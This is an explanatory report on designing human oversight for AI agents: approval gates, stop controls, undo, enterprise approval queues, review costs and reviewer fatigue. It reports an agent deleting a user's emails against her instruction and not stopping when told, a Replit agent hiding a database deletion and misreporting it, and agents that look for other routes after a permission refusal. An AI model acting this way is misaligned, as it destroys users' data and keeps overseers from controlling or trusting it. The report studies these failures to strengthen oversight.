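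Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the incident at a technology conference in Barcelona in March. She called for audits that trace an agent's whole process to find out what went wrong and who is responsible (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). In this case, a record of the text in the model's context before each deletion would settle the question about compaction.

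### Written instructions and enforced gates

An instruction such as Yue's works only if it is still in the model's context and the model interprets it correctly and follows it. At each step, the model reads its context and produces a tool call. If the instruction has dropped out of the context, or an email contains a planted instruction that contradicts it, the model may call for a deletion, and nothing else prevents the agent from carrying it out.

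A gate is a part of the software that receives the tool call before the email service does. It holds the call and passes it on only if it finds a matching approval. Without one, the emails stay where they are, even if the model forgets everything the user wrote. Yan uses the inbox incident to illustrate the difference between a gate and an instruction that the model can forget. Yan's permission prototype is such a gate.

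OpenClaw has a gate for commands. *Exec approvals* explains that the machine that will run a command first checks it against the user's policy and a list of permitted commands, then prompts the user for approval if the policy requires it. These prompts are off by default. The documentation describes the current version, but release notes from soon after the incident (OpenClaw, 2026) include fixes to command approvals, so some form of the gate existed by then. Yue's account doesn't mention a prompt, so she had probably left the gate off or allowed the commands in advance.

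Switching the gate on doesn't help if the permissions behind it are too broad. If one program can both search and delete email, a user who permits it so the agent can search has also permitted deletion. OpenClaw lets users write a narrower rule that covers only certain arguments, such as those for searching. But if a general rule for the same program remains on the list, it still allows deletion.

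When Yue asked the agent what had happened, it apologized and wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. According to Tom's Hardware, text in this file survives compaction. The new rule is therefore harder to lose, but it is still an instruction, so it works only if the model follows it. Anthropic recommends deny rules in Claude Code because instructions have this limitation.

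### Stopping an agent

The agent may have carried on after Yue told it to stop because of how she worded her messages. OpenClaw treats certain phrases as commands to end a run. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" was one of them, according to Tom's Hardware, but she never sent that word by itself. Compaction is a poor explanation because her messages were new.

A test version of OpenClaw released soon afterwards added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. These match two of her three messages, though the release notes don't mention her. The other message, "Stop don't do anything", isn't among the examples in the notes. A phrase still has to be the entire message, presumably so that an ordinary sentence containing "stop" doesn't end a run. Somebody watching their email disappear is unlikely to remember which phrases count. Any other wording reaches the model as ordinary text,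 which it may not process until the current work is finished, or may not act on.

Ending the process, as Yue did, works regardless of what the model has understood, but she could do it only at the Mac mini. A user can also revoke the agent's access to the email account. New commands then fail, even those from a second copy of the agent or a scheduled job. An action centre should offer both controls on the phone, since that may be the only device the user has to hand. Neither control restores deleted emails, and a command already sent may still take effect.

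Stopping an agent should also cancel any requests waiting for approval. In OpenClaw, a late approval can't restart a run the user has cancelled. Without this protection, a user could stop the agent and, an hour later, accidentally approve a deletion while clearing old prompts from the screen.

A designer can test a stop control by counting the actions that take effect after somebody uses it. The test should include stopping an agent in the middle of a long job, because an idle agent is easy to stop.

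### Why the agent can't report the damage

After a deletion, the user needs to know what is missing and whether it can be recovered, but the agent may give a wrong answer to either question. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's database during a 12-day experiment. Windows Central, which describes the loss as a code base, reports that the agent then hid the deletion and gave false information about it. The brief account doesn't cover how much the company recovered. It also leaves out the agent's instructions, so readers can't tell whether a gate was missing, as in Yue's case.

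A false report about recovery can make the damage worse. If an agent wrongly reports that no backup exists, the user may start over and might overwrite the backup. If it wrongly reports that everything has been restored, the user may not check until the backup has expired. An honest agent can make the same mistakes, because it may have no access to the backup system and guess.

OpenClaw's agent wrote afterwards that it had broken Yue's instruction, but that admission was also text from a model and is no better as evidence of which emails were missing. The screen should identify them by comparing the email account's contents before and after the run. For a database, it should count the records in the database itself and get the list of backups from the service that stores them.

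### Undo with a deadline

The simplest way to make deletion safer is to split it into stages, so that the agent moves an email to the trash and permanent deletion happens later. Yue's screenshot shows Gmail commands, and Google's *Gmail messages are missing* explains that Gmail permanently deletes emails after 30 days in the trash, or earlier if the user empties it. An email moved to the trash on 23 February would stay there until about 25 March.

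If an organisation uses Google Workspace, its administrator can also restore emails for 25 days after their permanent deletion, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. The administrator can't restore deleted drafts or labels, so someone who sorts their email with labels could get the messages back unsorted.

The agent must not be able to shorten these periods. An agent allowed to trash emails shouldn't also be allowed to empty the trash, or it could bypass the first stage. YoloFS applies a similar principle to files by keeping an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them.

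A trash folder also mixes the agent's deletions with the user's own. To undo only what the agent did, the user needs a list of actions that have taken effect and a separate list of those still waiting. Here is an invented screen for a run that the user stopped partway through:

| Status | Action | Source of the information | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 180 emails moved to the trash | The email account | Restore them until 25 March |
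| Unconfirmed | 20 more emails in a command with no result yet | The software that sent the command | Check the account before doing anything else |
| Pending | 400 emails proposed for the trash | The gate that holds the request | Approve, refuse or choose individual emails |

The "unconfirmed" row matters most just after a stop. A screen with only "done" and "not done" would have to list those 20 emails under one or the other without confirmation.

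The pending emails also need a rule for when nobody answers. By default, OpenClaw refuses a command if the prompt times out or can't reach the user. A user can change this setting so that an unanswered prompt places no extra limit on the command, which may then run without approval. For deletion, the default is clearly better, because leaving an email in the inbox for another day does little harm. An automated reviewer that hands difficult cases to a person, as Claude Code's does after repeated blocks, needs the same rule for when that person doesn't answer.

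Refusing an agent's request can cause harm. If an agent has cancelled one hotel booking and is waiting for permission to make another, a refusal leaves the traveller without a room. The agent should get approval for both steps before it starts, or make the new booking first.

### A test of verified state: Task-State Governance

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built and tested a screen that includes several of these features. Their system, TaskVM, is for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. The user specifies what should change, called the desired state, and what must stay the same, called the preserved state. The system then compares both with the observed state, which is what the applications currently display:

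Valid(T) ⇔ (S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", so a task T counts as complete only if the applications show every requested change and every protected item is intact. If a user postpones a meeting by a day, for example, the calendar entry should change but a flight booking should not. For Yue's request, every email in the inbox would have been protected. The check would have detected a missing email only after the deletion, so preventing the loss would still have required a gate.

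A separate model call checks the result using new screenshots, without seeing the agent's conversation. It also looks for evidence that the change happened during the run, so the agent gets no credit for something that was already true. This is better than trusting the agent's report, but the checker uses the same model as the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, and may miss the same errors. Screenshots also can't show everything. For example, a booking page may show a new date even though the airline's system hasn't processed the change.

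TaskVM sorts actions into those it can reverse, those it can only compensate for (for example, by sending a correction after a mistaken message), and those it can't undo. Before a rollback, the screen lists the steps it will restore and marks the effects that will remain. When the user pauses a run and changes the task, the software increases a counter and discards any action the agent prepared under the old number. This prevents outdated actions from starting but doesn't cancel those that have already gone out.

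Yang and colleagues first ran 36 tasks without human participants. TaskVM met every condition in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. That lead is too small to show a reliable advantage, and TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 tasks that tested this. The other agents never did, because they had no function for it.

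In the main user study, 37 people tried both TaskVM and a chat interface. They watched recorded runs and intervened when something went wrong, and the responses to their interventions were scripted. The recordings and scripts kept the agent's performance the same in both conditions.

| | TaskVM | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Sense of control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
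| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Questions about the current state answered correctly | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 s | 65.7 s |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |

People felt more in control with TaskVM and trusted the agent more, but they didn't intervene more successfully. Their better answers about the current state are encouraging, because a verified display is meant to make that state clear, but only eight people answered such questions in both conditions, too few to confirm a difference. More trust without better performance isn't necessarily an improvement. In Grunde-McLaughlin's study, a clearer interface made reviewers more confident in their mistakes.

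The intervention results are also odd. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 succeeded only with the chat interface, one failed with both and nobody succeeded with both. By chance alone, about nine people would have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the results to how individuals intervened, but differences in skill would normally make the same people succeed both times. How the tasks were assigned or scored may have decided many of the outcomes, so the equal totals are weak evidence that the two interfaces work equally well.

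Participants used an undo control when they could see one. They used rollback 17 times with TaskVM, including 13 times in tasks whose script didn't call for it. Fourteen people later returned to try TaskVM with a live agent and their own tasks, and two asked for automatic checkpoints before steps likely to fail. The returning group had found TaskVM much less demanding than the chat interface in the first study, so their enthusiasm may not be typical.

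Rollback was also the hardest feature to make reliable. Yang and colleagues ran 18 additional tests with conflicts and changes of goal, and TaskVM passed 17. The one failure was a rollback in which the confirming click and the application's signing window got out of sync.

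## Enterprise approval queues: routing, exceptions and cost

In a company, a request for approval often goes into a shared queue, and the person who answers it may know nothing about the task behind it, unlike Yue, who was watching her own agent delete her own email. The request has to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to decide it, and that person's time costs money. Microsoft Defender's Action center and UiPath's Action Center both give companies detailed control over who decides. Their instructions are less clear about what happens when nobody answers, and with one type of UiPath task, the agent may get no indication that a person refused.

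### A suspicious file in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender XDR looks for attacks on a company's devices, email and accounts. The items in its queue come from automated investigations and antivirus software, which don't necessarily use a language model, but the reviewer's job is much like supervising an AI agent.

Suppose an investigation turns up a suspicious file on an employee's laptop, and the proposed fix is to quarantine it so it can't run. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions in the Action center* says that Defender either does this immediately or waits for approval, depending on the threat and the company's settings. If it waits, the item appears on a "Pending" tab. Selecting it opens a pane with the details and buttons to approve or reject. Microsoft also includes a link to the full investigation and a "Go hunt" button, which lets reviewers search the company's security data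 themselves instead of relying on the investigation's account of the file.

Microsoft's *The Action center* lists who may approve or reject actions. For actions on a device's files, a reviewer needs either the Security Administrator role or a narrower role for that kind of action. For actions on email, a reviewer needs both the Security Administrator role and a separate permission to search and purge mail. Global Administrators can approve or reject any action, and Microsoft advises companies to have few of them.

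If the reviewer rejects the item, the file stays where it is. Microsoft urges reviewers to answer quickly so that investigations can finish, but its instructions include no deadline or default answer. Leaving a request unanswered is riskier here than in Yue's inbox, because a malicious file stays on the laptop until somebody acts.

A "History" tab records completed actions and whether each came from a person or from automation. A reviewer who learns that the file was harmless can use this tab to reverse the quarantine, including on other devices that held the same file. Only Security Administrators and Global Administrators can reverse it, so someone with the narrower role can apparently approve a quarantine that they can't undo.

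### An insurance claim in UiPath

UiPath sells software that automates office work. Its agents can send a case to a person, which UiPath calls an escalation, and the case then appears in Action Center. For example, an insurer's agent might escalate a claim when the repair bill exceeds the policy limit.

According to UiPath's *Escalations*, the developer writes a prompt that describes when the agent should escalate, and can also tell the agent to ask for confirmation before it uses a particular tool. Either way, the request depends on the model following an instruction, as it did with Yue's agent. UiPath's *Action Center release notes* (2026) describe an option added in April that lets a company set up escalations through the agent's guardrails. This would be more dependable if the guardrail runs outside the model.

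The reviewer sees a form whose fields the developer chooses and the agent fills in. If the agent misreads a repair bill, the form shows the wrong amount, and the reviewer can catch the error only if the developer has included the bill or a link to it. Reviewers can also answer from Outlook or Slack, according to a post on UiPath's forum, and a chat message may leave even less room for evidence.

The developer also decides who receives the claim. It can go to a named person or address, to everyone in a group, to group members in rotation, or to whichever member has the fewest pending tasks. The agent can also choose the recipient from a written description. UiPath's software checks the agent's choice against the company directory and leaves the task unassigned if it finds no match. The check confirms that the person exists, but not that they are allowed to approve a claim of this size. UiPath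 recommends a fixed recipient when the routing has to be guaranteed.

The developer sets whether the agent continues or ends after each answer the reviewer can give, so "Reject" stops the agent only if the developer has chosen "end" for it. In UiPath's tools for programmers, one type of task doesn't return which button the reviewer pressed. Unless the developer adds a field for the decision, the agent may receive only the status "completed" after either an approval or a rejection. Before relying on the queue, a company should reject a test request and check what the agent does next.

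These settings cover the answers a reviewer can give, but not what happens when no one answers. The guide that contains UiPath's *Creating agent escalations with Action apps* also covers a task timer, and the company should test what the agent does when the time runs out. A reviewer may also be unable to answer. UiPath says that in its Automation Suite edition, opening an escalation starts a small job on a machine, and the form fails to load if all the available capacity is in use.

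UiPath can also store the reviewer's decision in the agent's memory and use it to settle comparable cases without asking again. An older version of UiPath's documentation describes this as the default once a company turns memory on, though reviewers can opt out for each case. A reviewer who thinks they are deciding one claim may in effect be setting a rule for every later claim that the software treats as comparable. The form should make this clear beside the button.

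### Confirmation and return of control in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Agents has two options for human confirmation, user confirmation and return of control. Amazon Web Services' *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates them with an employee who asks for three days off. With user confirmation, the employee can only confirm or reject the request. With return of control, the company's application can show them an editable form, where they might notice that the leave starts on a Sunday and change the date. The application, not the agent, then submits the corrected request.

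Return of control passes control from the agent to the developer's application, not necessarily to a person. In an example from AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, the application looks up the weather in Seattle and sends the result back to the agent without human approval. A company can count return of control as human review only if its application presents the decision to a person.

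With return of control, the application also has to check any changes the employee makes after the agent's own check. For example, the agent may confirm that a request for three days off fits within the employee's balance of five. If the employee then changes the form to 100 days, the application has to reject the request.

AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a defence against prompt injection, and the agent can't run an action that the user denies. But the person confirming is usually the one who made the request, so they can tell whether the agent understood them but not necessarily whether the company should allow the request.

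AWS has renamed Amazon Bedrock Agents to Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. AWS directs new customers to a newer platform, AgentCore, where it says a company can add a human approval step to the workflow around an agent.

### Sending each exception to the right person

In the example log for the invoice task, three invoices had no matching payment and one was unreadable. The agent also needed approval for the email to the auditor. A company might route these as follows:

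| Item | Who receives it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three invoices without a payment, shown together | An accounts clerk who knows the suppliers | Leave them out of the total and list them in the report |
| One unreadable invoice | Someone who can ask the supplier for a new copy | Leave it out of the total and send a reminder |
| Email to the auditor | A finance manager who didn't start the task | Hold the email and ask a deputy the next day |

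Grouping requests saves time when the same judgement applies to every request in the group. Defender lets a reviewer approve several requests at once if the proposed actions are of the same type. But 40 requests to quarantine a file might include 39 for copies of one malicious program and one for a payroll tool that Defender has misidentified. It would be safer to group requests by file and evidence, and to let the reviewer remove individual requests from the group.

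Many cases don't need human review. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests choosing which cases to review by their effect on customers, the money at risk, whether the action is reversible and how uncertain the case is. On this view, a large transfer to a new recipient may deserve review, but gathering documents within tight permissions may not. Pan also wants firms to find out where review catches serious problems or changes what an agent does, and where it only causes delay. A queue can collect some of this evidence by recording each change a reviewer makes.

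Rotating tasks or giving them to the least busy person spreads the work evenly, but it assumes that everyone in the group is equally able to judge every task. A claim that depends on whether a roof was sound should go to someone who knows about roofs, even if they have more tasks waiting.

Every request also needs an expiry time, because the facts can change while it waits. The harm that inaction could do should determine what happens when a request expires. The queue can reasonably cancel a request to email an auditor, but it should pass a request about a suspected virus to someone on call.

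Separating the requester from the approver guards against people approving their own work without proper scrutiny. In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every code change made with AI assistance, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A senior engineer who saw only the resulting code change could easily have missed the bad advice behind it.

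An independent approver may not know what the requester meant, such as which job "my stale job" refers to. For a serious action, it makes sense to ask the requester whether the action is what they wanted and the approver whether the company allows it. If both read the same summary and press the same button, the second approval may add little.

### Amazon's case for permission policies

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on repeated approval in a June 2026 interview with The Register. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his view that reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency.

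Brandwine calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal. Unlike tiredness, which may pass after a break, this carelessness will probably persist because the reviewer has learned that careless approvals have no consequences. Neither The Next Web nor the French technology site Clubic reports any measurements behind his account, so it is an experienced manager's judgement and not a finding about how fast reviewers decline.

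Amazon instead limits what its agents can do. Fixed rules ban the most destructive actions, such as deleting entire servers, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions. Software then generates narrower permissions for each task, based on what the user is trying to do. Each agent has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for an outage it causes, even if they didn't approve the step that caused it.

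*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes software AWS sells that intercepts calls between an agent and its tools and allows or denies each one. It blocks any call that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. In one example from AWS, an agent may issue refunds only below $500. A company can run its policies in a log-only mode first to see what they would have blocked.

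Fatigue doesn't affect these policies, but they check only the conditions written into them. The refund rule would allow a $499 refund to the wrong customer. It would also allow ten refunds of $499, since it limits each refund and not the total. The policies cover only calls that go through AWS's gateway, as AWS notes, so a company has to make sure its agents have no other route to the same tools.

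Brandwine also described agents that fixate on one way of reaching a goal. An agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete it and build a new one. If the software replies only that the agent lacks permission, the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. He said that explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service, and including that limit in the original instructions, produced "dramatically better results", though the reports include no figures. This is plausible because an agent that knows the reason for a refusal can also rule out other commands with the same effect.

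A "Reject" button should let the reviewer give a short reason, such as "this would take the customer database offline", and the software should pass it to the agent. The software must also keep blocking the rejected action, because the agent may ignore the reason.

Amazon's March rule for senior engineers need not conflict with Brandwine's position, because reviewing a complete code change is different from approving an agent's steps several times a minute, and he didn't propose removing people altogether. The same problem could return if engineers produce so many AI-assisted changes that their senior colleagues spend all day approving them. In November, AWS chief executive Matt Garman also emphasised limits on access, along with stricter controls and continuous monitoring, according to Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026).

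### What review costs

The cost of reviewing an agent's work is harder to see than the bill for its model use because it is often part of somebody's salary. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of variable run costs for an agent doing a customer service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, frequently make up 20 to 25%.

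Pan's article presents these figures as McKinsey's findings about a banking customer-service agent, which could suggest that someone measured a particular system. McKinsey presents them as a general estimate and doesn't explain how it reached them. The figures exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total cost. McKinsey notes that coding agents have significant token costs, so their cost breakdown could be quite different.

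The estimate is believable even if people review only a minority of cases. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs in bank customer onboarding. To illustrate with invented usage and salary figures, suppose a run uses 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, which would cost $0.40 at the prices McKinsey gives for GPT-5.5 in July 2026. If a $60-an-hour expert reviews 15% of runs for eight minutes each, review adds an average of $1.20 per run, or 75% of the $1.60 total.

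If McKinsey's cost breakdown is right, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by 10 to 12.5%, and halving review time would cut them by 35 to 37.5%. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that it produces fewer exceptions and simpler reviews. Companies will be tempted to cut review time by rushing reviewers instead, which lowers the recorded cost but may let more bad requests through.

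### How many reviewers a queue needs

A decision with the consequence ledger took a median of about 33 seconds. At that speed, 100 requests an hour take 55 minutes to review. A thousand an hour take 9 hours and 10 minutes, so a company needs at least ten people who do nothing else. If each person can review for 45 minutes of every hour, it needs 13.

Even 100 requests an hour may be too many for one person, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

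W = s · ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average review time and ρ is the share of each hour that the reviewer spends reviewing.

| Requests an hour | Review time needed | Average wait with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27.5 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 100 | 55 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| 110 | 60.5 minutes | Keeps growing |

Increasing the requests from 50 to 100 makes the wait 13 times as long, and an agent that stops for each answer is idle for all of it. A reviewer who sees the queue growing also has a reason to read less of each request.

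Standing rules or an automated reviewer could settle 900 of the 1,000 requests and leave 100 for a person. Those 100 would probably be harder than average and take longer than 33 seconds each, so the company might still need two or three reviewers. The company also has to consider how quickly the reviewers' attention declines, which is not included in this estimate.

### Costs and savings on the screen

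An action centre can show what a run has cost so far and its estimated total cost. The company can also set a budget that triggers a warning when exceeded and a hard cap that stops the run. For the invoice task, the screen might show $1.80 spent, an estimated total of $2.50, a budget of $3 and a cap of $5.

Companies need to check estimates and budgets against actual bills. In McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?*, 93% of respondents to one survey reported exceeding their AI budgets. A hard spending cap is more dependable, but it can stop an agent between two linked steps, such as cancelling one hotel booking and making another. The software should check that enough money remains for both steps before the agent starts the first. A cap on model charges doesn't limit what the agent buys, so purchases need a separate cap.

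The reviewer's time could have a budget too. If the invoice task is allowed five minutes of review, an agent that sends 40 separate questions will quickly exceed it. The screen could then warn the agent's operator that the agent needs better rules or should group its questions.

Some cost figures could bias the reviewer toward approving. Suppose a refund request shows "Approving saves $12 of staff time" above the buttons. If a wrong approval costs the company $5,000, approving is worthwhile on average only when the chance of a mistake is below 0.24%. The screen shows the saving but not the possible loss. A running total of money saved would make this worse, because every refusal would look like a cost, while the cost of a bad approval might appear weeks later in another department's accounts. Showing that a run has already cost $38 could also push a reviewer to approve its result so that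 the money doesn't seem wasted.

These effects are inferred from the incentives the display creates, not from an experiment. A company could test them by showing the savings to half of its reviewers, giving both halves the same mix of good and bad requests, and comparing their catch rates and false refusal rates. Until then, it would be safer to keep savings in a monthly report and show reviewers only the costs that depend on the decision, such as the size of the refund and whether the company could get it back.

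## Keeping the reviewer able to judge: friction, test cases and legal duties

The staffing estimates for an approval queue hold only if reviewers stay as capable after a year of approvals as they were on the first day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Samir Passi of Data & Society, argues that supervising an agent wears away the skills needed to supervise it. The paper proposes several remedies. Making people think before they see the AI's advice reduced mistakes in one well-known experiment, though later results are mixed. Planting known bad requests in the queue is a good way to measure reviewers' performance, but less certain to improve it.

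### How oversight could weaken the overseer

The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a machine can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on. The operator is then poorly prepared for the rare, difficult cases the machine hands over.

Suppose an accounts clerk used to match invoices by hand and knew which suppliers sent duplicates. After a year of approving an agent's matches, the clerk may have forgotten, and a new colleague may never have learned. Taking a break restores a tired reviewer's attention but not this knowledge.

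Mitchell and colleagues describe a second way oversight could get worse. Developers train models on human feedback and often judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful. The paper presents this as a potential loop and doesn't document a product in which it has happened.

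The evidence that reviewers lose skills is suggestive, drawn from earlier kinds of automation, people who write or make decisions with AI help, and developers' own accounts of supervising coding agents. One study cited in the paper found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is very different from approving payments. The paper describes no direct test, which would measure the same reviewers' skills before and after months of approving agents' actions.

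### The proposed remedies and the objections to them

Some remedies add friction, meaning deliberate effort before an approval. Reviewers might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A written answer also leaves a record the company can examine later.

Other remedies involve monitoring the reviewer. A company could check whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they still ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. People also learn to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target, and a reviewer who is being timed can leave a request open while doing something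 else. Shorter review times don't prove carelessness, as the breast screening experts showed.

The paper recommends that reviewers regularly practise without AI to preserve their skills. The clerk could match a sample of invoices by hand each month, which would also give the company an independent result to compare with the agent's. Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks are meant to limit fatigue, though with rotation a case can pass to someone who doesn't know its history.

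The paper also recommends that companies choose overseers who have the expertise to judge the work and don't benefit from approving it, and that they stop rewarding overseers for volume. A company can arrange this for payments. But someone who uses an agent to clear their own inbox always benefits from letting it continue, so the overseer and the beneficiary can't be different people.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a changing plan. The second task is harder, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

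Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that better tools are necessary, but a reader has to be alert and knowledgeable to use them, and no interface can fix a badly chosen reviewer or an exhausting shift. Results from Grunde-McLaughlin's combined interface support this reply, since clearer evidence came with more confidence in wrong answers.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that companies have to supervise the agents they have now. It also predicts that flexible agents will keep failing sometimes, because different users want conflicting things.

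### Thinking before accepting advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested friction with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which encouraged them to think first. They had to make their own choice before the advice appeared, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well people picked the right ingredient to remove.

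| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to the share of correct choices. The averages imply that people in the forcing groups were right about 67% of the time when the advice was good, compared with 72% for people who saw it immediately. In an approval prompt, the same effect would mean that reviewers catch more bad requests but also refuse more good ones.

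The evidence for a trade-off between how much a design helps people and how well they rate it is weaker than the published summary suggests. The summary says people gave their worst ratings to the designs that helped most, but when asked whether they would like to use the system often, they rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, but this correlation doesn't show that forcing caused the dislike.

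Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, it raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which may be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove.

Later studies had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. It also cites a set of five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. If that holds for agents, a question before the "Approve" button will help most when the evidence is one click away.

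*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to agent supervision. Its 214 participants received five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both, and some just clicked "Proceed".

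People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. But neither group differed reliably from the people who only clicked "Proceed". After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions question was associated with lower odds of an accurate judgement than no question at all, which conflicts with the unadjusted ranking. In their summary, they recommend the assumptions question as the most effective, but the results don't support that much confidence. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so asking reviewers which prompt they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

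### Why people miss rare dangers

The people in these experiments saw bad advice often. In a real queue, bad advice may appear a few times a year, and research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

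Experts also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than had been missed in ordinary work.

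Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. People may become worse at telling targets from harmless items (their sensitivity, d′), or they may demand more evidence before reporting a target (their criterion, c). Applied to approvals, where reporting a target means refusing a request, the standard model is:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false refusal rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) catches 84% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 16% of legitimate ones. If the criterion rises to 1, the reviewer catches 50% and wrongly refuses 2%, even though they are just as able to tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones.

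In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required stronger evidence before reporting one, and this criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the true average may be lower.

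The shift is partly sensible. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, the stricter criterion in the example prevents about 135 wrong refusals and lets through fewer than two more dangerous requests. This makes things worse overall only if one dangerous approval does more harm than about 80 wrong refusals. Deleting a database can easily do that much harm, but the reviewer experiences the wrong refusals every day and may never see the damage.

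### Planting artificial threats

Some airports address this problem with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was artificial, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that airports with the system had higher detection rates than airports without it, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

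They then tested whether planted targets improve detection of the real ones. Students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O, with extra screens mixed in that always contained a target. After each extra screen, a red circle showed where the target was. In an experiment with 32 students, the extra screens raised detection of the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no reliable increase in false alarms.

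The benefit was narrow. When every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking suggested they had learned to look first at shapes resembling the planted target.

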